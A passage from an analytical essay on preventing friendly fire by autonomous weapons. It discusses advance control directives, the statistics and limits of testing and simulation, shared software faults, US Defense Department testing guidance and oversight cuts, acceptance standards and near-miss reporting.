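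The directive would describe the system's capabilities and weaknesses, the terrain and weather it needs, and the missions it may carry out. It would also state the commander's goals and attitude to risk, the legal rules, who is responsible for each function, and what happens if the system is damaged. The system would keep records so that investigators could examine its actions.

Commanders would prepare the directive with lawyers, engineers and experienced operators, using simulations. In simulation, they could slow down a missile defence that takes seconds, or speed up an undersea patrol that lasts weeks, until people can follow the decisions. A commander could then think carefully about choices that nobody could supervise well at their real speed.

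McGeehan prefers to give autonomous systems short orders that state the purpose and limits of a mission and leave the method open. Officers call this *mission command*, and it works well when units lose contact with headquarters. Devitt expects orders for machines to need much more detail than orders for people, with many options worked out beforehand. Her approach seems safer for preventing friendly fire. McGeehan notes that mission command among people depends partly on neighbouring units telling each other what they are doing. A drone with no link can't exchange this information.

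Nobody has tested an advance control directive. Devitt describes an existing wargame tool that can delay messages and corrupt sensor data, and suggests that designers could build similar environments for preparing directives. The tool shows that some of the necessary simulation is feasible, but not that the resulting directives would prevent mistakes.

She also admits that, according to the medical evidence, directives often fail to improve the outcomes that matter, because a patient's condition changes and the document doesn't fit the decision doctors face. She replies that people can restrict a machine to a narrower set of tasks, and that a machine won't change its mind about the agreement.

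Restricting an autonomous weapon's tasks helps because its directive then has fewer situations to cover. A directive for a torpedo sent against one ship has far fewer to cover than one for a drone searching a battlefield. But a weapon that keeps following an order after circumstances change can endanger a friendly platoon, even if the order was reasonable when the commander signed it.

The medical comparison is also weaker for friendly fire because a patient accepts risks to himself, while a commander who signs a control directive accepts risks for soldiers who may never have heard of it. A useful directive would therefore name the units that must know about the weapon and the person who will warn them if plans change. It could also require someone to confirm, just before launch, that those units have received the message.

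### Does deciding earlier prevent friendly fire?

CNA argues that forces have reduced mistakes more successfully by making decisions earlier than by relying on the person at the trigger. Its main evidence comes from Afghanistan after 2009. Commanders there positioned snipers beforehand, for example, so that troops would need artillery or bombs less. Such planning left soldiers with fewer decisions to make under fire.

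The evidence concerns civilian casualties, and the troops in Afghanistan could still decide not to fire at the last moment. It supports better planning alongside that human judgement, but doesn't show what happens when planning has to replace it, as it does for a weapon with no link to an operator.

CNA does apply its argument to friendly fire in the case of the F/A-18 that a Patriot missile shot down in 2003. It lists five earlier opportunities for control that people missed:

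| Missed opportunity | Would it help a weapon with no link? |
|---|---|
| Choosing where to place the Patriot batteries | Yes, planners can choose the area beforehand |
| Setting up corridors for returning aircraft | Yes, if pilots can keep to them |
| Building a shared picture with the radar aircraft | No, not after launch |
| Operators comparing their tracks with other information | No, not after launch |
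| Telling higher headquarters about engagements | No, not after launch |

According to CNA, an American radar aircraft was tracking the jet as friendly while the Patriot system classified it as unknown. Three of the five opportunities therefore depended on information that somebody had or could have obtained during the flight. This judgement concerns one incident, but it suggests that planning and live contact protect friendly forces in different ways.

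CNA also says that American forces found friendly fire easier to reduce than civilian casualties, partly because friendly units can share information. That is a strong reason to expect advance control to protect friendly forces better than civilians. A commander can order his own platoon, but not every civilian, to stay out of an area. The advantage shrinks after the link fails, because the weapon can't use the platoon's later position reports.

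Following the plan perfectly won't remove this problem. CNA cites a 2015 study in which self-driving cars were five times as likely as ordinary cars to be in a crash, although they were never at fault. The data are too old to be good evidence about today's cars, but a system can still be involved in an accident without being at fault. If the platoon strays into the search area and the drone kills one of its tank crews, investigators may blame the platoon for breaking the plan and find that the drone operated exactly as ordered.

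The ICRC objects that the user of an autonomous weapon can't determine in advance who or what it will strike, or exactly when and where. It therefore wants commanders to consider every strike that could happen anywhere in the search area, at any time during the search. It calls for limits on target types, duration, area and scale, and for human supervisors who can intervene. It also calls for a ban on autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people.

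The objection is correct about the searching drone, whose user doesn't know which tank it will attack. But he doesn't always need to know that to prevent friendly fire. If he can be sure that no friendly tanks will be in the area for the next 30 minutes, the drone can't hit one there, whichever target it selects. For friendly fire, the ICRC's requirement to consider every possible strike then becomes a manageable check of friendly plans and positions. This check is much harder near a moving front or where allies don't share their plans.

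The ICRC would also restrict autonomous weapons to situations without civilians. This doesn't necessarily protect friendly troops, because ground that civilians have fled may be full of soldiers from both sides. CNA notes that civilians may also be rare in air defence, but the risk of friendly fire remains. The ICRC's proposed ban on targeting people would help more directly, since foot patrols are among the friendly forces least likely to carry a transponder. However, a weapon limited to targeting vehicles could still hit those carrying friendly troops.

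Supporters of autonomous weapons argue that machines neither panic nor tire. Devitt makes the milder point that even well-qualified people can be too exhausted or overloaded to decide properly. The pilot near Kandahar in 2002 claimed self-defence and bombed Canadian soldiers despite an order to hold fire. An uncrewed aircraft could have obeyed that order without risking a pilot's life, if its link was working.

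A machine's calmness seems most likely to help prevent friendly-fire incidents caused by inexperience or poor fire discipline, but Shrader blamed poor coordination between units for more than twice as many ground incidents. A weapon with no communications link can't coordinate with anyone after launch, so it might do worse in those cases. Tiredness may have contributed to incidents in both groups, so this division is rough.

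People still have to prepare the weapon, and an exhausted officer may enter the wrong search area. A pilot sent there might see friendly vehicles and ask whether the boundary was right.

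## Judging whether the risk to friendly forces is low enough

An official who has to accept or refuse a weapon needs to know how often it is likely to attack friendly forces. The expected number of wrongful engagements is

*W* = *q* × *N*,

where *q* is the chance that the weapon wrongly engages a friend in one encounter, and *N* is the number of encounters with friends that the force expects. An encounter might be one friendly jet flying past a missile battery, or one platoon crossing a drone's search area.

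A small *q* can be misleading. Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, points out that policymakers would reject a weapon with a 1 in 10 chance of fratricide but might think 1 in 10,000 fairly safe. Even at 1 in 10,000, a weapon that encountered friendly forces millions of times, as the Defense Science Board said Patriot did, could cause hundreds of fratricides in a major campaign.

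This multiplication works only if *q* is the risk per event and *N* is the number of those same events. The board's figure of millions referred to possible observations, not flights. Over the 41,000 coalition sorties, a risk of 1 in 10,000 per sortie would mean about four wrongful engagements. The official should therefore ask what the testers counted as one trial.

*N* is often easier to reduce than *q*. If planners keep most friendly units out of a search area and *N* falls from 1,000 to 10, the expected number of wrongful engagements falls by 99 per cent with no change to the software.

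### What a clean record proves

Suppose a weapon meets friends in 300 independent trials and never engages one. That doesn't show that *q* is zero, because a weapon with a small *q* would often get through 300 trials without a mistake. Testers can instead ask which *q* would produce a clean record only 5 per cent of the time:

(1 − *q*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, which gives *q* ≈ 1 per cent.

This is the 95 per cent upper bound. The true risk may be far lower, but the trials can't rule out a risk of nearly 1 per cent, or about 100 wrongful engagements in 10,000 encounters.

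For small risks, the number of clean trials needed is about three divided by the bound. A single wrongful engagement during the test raises it by more than half:

| Upper bound on *q* | Clean trials needed | Trials needed with one mistake | Wrongful engagements in 10,000 encounters at the bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | 470 | 100 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 4,700 | 10 |
| 0.01% | 30,000 | 47,000 | 1 |

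A test range that stages 50 encounters a day would need 600 days for 30,000 trials.

A weapon also has to be much safer than the limit to have a good chance of passing. One with a true risk of 1 in 30,000 is three times safer than a limit of 1 in 10,000 requires, yet it will get through 30,000 trials without a mistake only 37 per cent of the time. An official who insists on a clean record will therefore refuse some acceptable weapons. But if the maker can repeat the test until the record is clean, bad weapons will eventually pass too.

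### Trials that resemble one another

These figures assume independent trials. Suppose the 300 trials are ten situations repeated 30 times each, and the software always gives the same answer in the same situation. The testers then have only ten independent results, and the upper bound is 26 per cent instead of 1 per cent.

The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) likewise states that repeating a test under identical conditions shows how much a system's behaviour varies, but little about how it will behave under other conditions. The guidebook estimates that weather, terrain, bystanders, friendly units and enemy actions could easily combine into billions or trillions of situations.

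Testers don't have to try every possible situation. If they could draw 300 at random from the coming war and saw no mistakes, the upper bound on the mistake rate would be 1 per cent, however many situations were possible. But nobody knows in advance how common each situation will be, so testers can't draw such a sample. Even a random sample could easily miss a rare situation that causes many of the mistakes. For example, 300 random trials have only about a one in four chance of including a dangerous situation that arises in one encounter in 1,000.

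Testers can deal with this by testing each condition separately and weighting the results by how often they expect it to occur. In this invented example, half the expected mistakes come from a tenth of 1 per cent of encounters:

| Condition | Encounters in 10,000 | Risk in each | Expected wrongful engagements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything works | 9,700 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.1 |
| IFF has failed | 200 | 1 in 200 | 1 |
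| Friendly position is out of date | 90 | 1 in 100 | 0.9 |
| Both faults at once | 10 | 1 in 5 | 2 |

If engineers improve the weapon and it then completes 300 trials with both faults present without attacking a friend, the bound for that row falls to about 0.1 wrongful engagements. Another 300 trials with everything working would help very little. The result still depends on the forecast in the second column. If jamming makes the double fault ten times as common, the unimproved weapon would be expected to attack 20 friends in that condition instead of two.

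### What simulation can add

A computer can simulate thousands of encounters overnight, including some too dangerous to stage, such as firing at a crewed jet. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which sets rules for the operational testing of autonomous and AI-enabled systems, tells testers to combine live equipment with simulation to explore failures and degraded conditions safely.

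However, every run of a simulation shares its designers' assumptions. If they gave all friendly tanks an unmodified outline, 30,000 runs provide no evidence about tanks with improvised anti-drone cages. Designers also can't simulate an interaction nobody has thought of. Scharre describes eight F-22 fighters whose onboard computers shut down when the jets crossed the international date line on their first Pacific deployment. Testing had not revealed that crossing the line would affect the software.

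Simulation is therefore better for finding mistakes than for proving that there are none. Testers can use it to search for situations in which the weapon attacks friendly forces, then re-create a sample of them in live trials on a range. If the simulation predicts two wrongful engagements in 100 difficult encounters and the live trials produce ten, the simulation leaves out something important, and its results deserve less trust even in other conditions where it showed no wrongful engagements.

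### One fault in every copy

An average risk also doesn't show how mistakes might be distributed. Scharre argues that a person's mistake is usually individual, whereas a software flaw in one autonomous weapon is likely to exist in every identical weapon. Thousands of those weapons might therefore make the same mistake in the same way, which is very unlikely among thousands of soldiers.

Suppose a force has 100 crews, and each has an independent 1 per cent chance of attacking one friend during a campaign. The expected number of attacks on friends is one, and the chance of more than five is below 0.1 per cent. If the force instead has 100 identical weapons, with a 1 per cent chance that they all share a fault that makes each attack one friend, the expected number is still one. But the force now has a 99 per cent chance of no attacks on friends and a 1 per cent chance of 100.

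The harm a fault does also depends on how long it lasts before someone can step in. Scharre compares four anti-radar weapons that might all carry the same faulty seeker. A HARM missile flies for about four and a half minutes towards a radar its operator has chosen. A Harpy munition can search for more than two and a half hours but destroys only one target. A hypothetical drone that needs approval for each shot gives its controller a chance to stop it after one mistake, while one that doesn't need approval could keep attacking friendly forces until it runs out of missiles.

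He doubts that testing can settle the matter. He draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents", which holds that complex systems whose parts affect one another quickly will eventually have accidents. The rate of these accidents is also hard to predict. Before the space shuttle *Challenger* was lost in 1986, NASA engineers put the risk of losing a shuttle as high as about 1 in 100, while managers put it as low as 1 in 100,000.

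The US Navy has since provided an example of a shared fault. After the *Gettysburg* shot down a friendly jet, a Navy officer told reporters that the problem of getting IFF to work with other systems was "not just a cruiser issue" but "across the board", according to TWZ. Other crews may have worked around the fault or never met the same combination of problems, but an autonomous weapon would not have had a crew to work around it.

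The Navy's response also supports the best reply to Scharre, that engineers can correct a software fault in every system that has it. The officer said the Navy had worked with industry to fix the IFF software. Retraining people takes longer, and their replacements have to learn the same lessons. People can share a mistake too. In Zabul, the controller and the whole B-1B crew wrongly believed that the aircraft's pod could detect infrared strobes.

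This reply helps more the sooner someone notices the fault. A fault that causes two wrongful engagements a day across the force will cause two if commanders ground the weapons after one day, but 20 if they need ten days to recognise the pattern. Weapons that are already searching without a link can't receive a correction, and a bad correction can give every weapon a new fault. A force could limit the danger of a bad correction by updating five weapons out of 100 first and keeping the old version ready. The 2024 manual requires testers to support monitoring of weapons in service, including the ability to go back to an earlier version or a safer mode.

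### What a test should vary

A test for friendly fire has to include friends who look like enemies. Five conditions matter most, because each has defeated an earlier safeguard or could easily do so:

| Condition | How to create it | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Stale positions | Move a patrol after its last report | Attacks on the patrol, by age of the report |
| Failed IFF | Switch off a friendly transponder without telling the crew | Friends engaged after they fail to reply |
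| Friends using enemy equipment | Give both sides the same vehicles, with mud and improvised armour | Friends labelled hostile, separately for each model |
| Lost links | Cut the link before launch, during the search and just before an attack | Whether the weapon stops when it should, and what it attacks if it doesn't |
| Tired crews | Insert a wrong label late in a long, quiet watch | Wrong shots stopped, compared with a rested crew |

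Testers should also combine these conditions. A weapon might handle a failed transponder by relying on position reports, and a stale position report by relying on IFF, but attack a friend when the transponder has failed and the report is stale. Five conditions that are each present or absent make 32 combinations, so 300 trials would allow only about nine trials of each. Testers could use simulation to find the worst few combinations and devote most of the live trials to those.

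Testers should also report how many enemies the weapon failed to engage at the same settings, as they should when judging air defence operators. If the maker reduces wrongful engagements by making the weapon more cautious, testers need to measure both rates again.

### What American guidance requires

The department's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons, annotated by Scharre (2023), requires realistic testing. The 2024 manual gives much more detail on how to do it. Testers must have data that the developers have never seen, which should include unfamiliar conditions and erroneous inputs. They must assess the consequences of possible errors and whether users can recognise unexpected behaviour and react in time. They must also track changes to a model and how those changes affect earlier test results.

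The manual is binding, but it does not set a number of trials or a maximum rate of wrongful engagements. It also excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error, because the department considered its procedures for testing them immature. The rules for autonomous systems could therefore fail to fully cover a weapon that relies on either.

The Department of Defense guidebook *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) advises developers to test whether a system behaves unexpectedly and whether people trust it about as much as it deserves. A September 2025 guidebook on autonomous systems recommends tracking failures and incorrect decisions over time, and continuing to test a system after the military accepts it.

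It also recommends *runtime assurance*, in which a simpler program monitors the main program and can override it. The idea goes back at least to the Defense Science Board's *Summer Study on Autonomy* (2016), which called for people or machines to be able to tell whether a deployed system was still working within its competence. A monitor could reliably block a shot outside an agreed area. It would be much less useful for preventing a shot at a friendly tank inside the area, because it would have to identify the tank correctly when the main program had not.

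In 2026 the Pentagon issued a manual on cyber testing during development that applies to all its systems (Jamison, 2026, *War Department Issues Cyber Developmental Test & Evaluation Manual*). Such testing matters for friendly fire if an enemy could alter a weapon's map or target list, but the manual doesn't set a limit on how often a weapon may mistake a friend for an enemy.

### Fewer people to check the tests

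The office that independently oversees operational testing shrank as the guidance grew. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a cut from 126 authorised civilian posts to 30. Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026), drawing on a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), says the number had risen back to 45 by September 2025. Before the cut the office had 82 civilians and 12 military staff, according to Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025), so some of its civilian posts were already empty.

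The office oversaw 173 programmes in fiscal 2025, down from 265 in fiscal 2024, partly because some had finished testing or been cancelled. But GAO found that the cuts had also reduced the office's capacity to oversee the remaining 173. Staff had to take on more programmes, often outside their expertise, and reported particular gaps in electronic warfare. Those gaps matter here because jamming can cut a weapon's link and interfere with IFF.

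GAO identified a risk but did not confirm that any faulty weapon had reached troops. The armed services still have their own test teams, so the main loss is in independent checking. A letter to Hegseth published by Sen. Elizabeth Warren's office (2026) cites GAO and adds that the testing office lost senior civilians who had helped it deal with the military leaders of weapons programmes on more equal terms.

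Outsiders can also see less of the test results. Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026) reports that the office removed its reports from public access, including some that had been available for years. A defence official said that adversaries could use AI to build profiles of American weaknesses from the reports. This is a reasonable concern about detailed results, but an ally whose troops will work beside a weapon still needs to know how it behaved when IFF failed.

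### As good as the crew, or better?

An official who knew the risk exactly would still have to decide how much of it to accept. The 2023 directive refers to "acceptable levels" but gives no number. The official could require the weapon to do as well as the crew it replaces, require it to do better, or set a fixed limit on the risk.

| Standard | Data needed | Do the data exist? |
|---|---|---|
| As good as the crew | Both error rates in the same conditions, and how much worse the weapon may be before it fails | Seldom, because forces rarely count the friends that crews correctly spared |
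| Better than the crew | Both error rates, and enough trials to show a difference | Seldom, for the same reason |
| Fixed ceiling | The weapon's error rate, the expected encounters and a limit on wrongful engagements | Testers can measure the rate and planners can forecast encounters, but somebody has to choose the limit |

The guidebook on autonomous systems favours human performance as a benchmark, but says that suitable standards for human operators may not exist or may not fit an autonomous system. For example, Patriot's two wrong shots in 11 engagements can't be used as the crew's risk of wrongly firing in each encounter, because the figure leaves out all the friendly aircraft that nobody fired at.

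Testers could measure crews on the same range as the weapon, but that takes many trials. If a crew wrongly engages one friend in 1,000 and the weapon engages one in 2,000, testers would need about 47,000 trials of each to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level.

The comparison can also mislead if the weapon changes how often the force encounters friendly units. A weapon with half the crew's risk per encounter will cause 50 per cent more wrongful engagements if commanders use it so widely that encounters triple. A weapon that matches the crew on average is arguably worse than the crew, because a fault shared across weapons could cause many mistakes at once.

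A fixed ceiling is more practical because it doesn't require data about crews, but a badly chosen one can lead to more deaths. If the ceiling is 1 in 10,000, the weapon's risk is 2 in 10,000 and the crew's is 5 in 10,000, an official who follows the ceiling will refuse the weapon and keep the more dangerous option. He should therefore check the ceiling against whatever evidence about crews he has.

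On present evidence, an official could reasonably start with a ceiling on *W*, then accept the weapon only for tasks where the tests support it. Three hundred clean trials are far too few to support 10,000 encounters, but if planners expect only ten, in conditions like those of the trials, the upper bound on expected wrongful engagements is about 0.1. The guidebook calls this step-by-step approval *task-based certification*. It helps only if commanders don't later use the original approval to justify sending the weapon into a busier area.

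### Learning from near misses

Once a weapon is in service, near misses can provide evidence much faster than wrongful engagements. For example, the software might recommend a friendly jet as a target, only for the operator to refuse, or a drone might select a friendly tank but run out of permitted time before attacking.

Suppose a fault makes each of 100 batteries label a friendly aircraft hostile once every 50 days. A crew that sees one strange label in that time may dismiss it as a glitch. Across the force, though, there are two a day on average, so an analyst who receives every report could see a pattern within a week and warn all 100 crews before any of them fires.

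A reporting system is little use if crews don't report faults properly, as happened with IFF on the *Gettysburg*. Automatic logs would help because they don't depend on a tired sailor deciding a problem is worth reporting. They should record the software version, the age of position reports, the state of the link and the reason the weapon did not fire.

Software can't always detect its own near misses, though. If it labels a friendly tank hostile and the tank drives out of range, the log will show an enemy that escaped, so someone has to compare the log with friendly movements afterwards. Crews also need to be able to report their own mistakes without expecting punishment for every one.

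Sustained attention to safety can prevent accidents, as the US Navy's submarine safety programme shows. Scharre cites testimony from 2003 that the Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat between 1915 and 1963, but had lost none certified under the programme, which began in 1963. He doubts that many armed forces could apply the same discipline to every autonomous weapon.

Near-miss counts also need careful interpretation. If reports double after a new system arrives, the weapon may be more dangerous, or crews may have started reporting incidents they used to ignore. Analysts can better distinguish these explanations if they know how many friends each weapon encountered. They would then have a running estimate of *q* from actual service, and the official who accepted the weapon could withdraw approval before *W* becomes a count of actual deaths.
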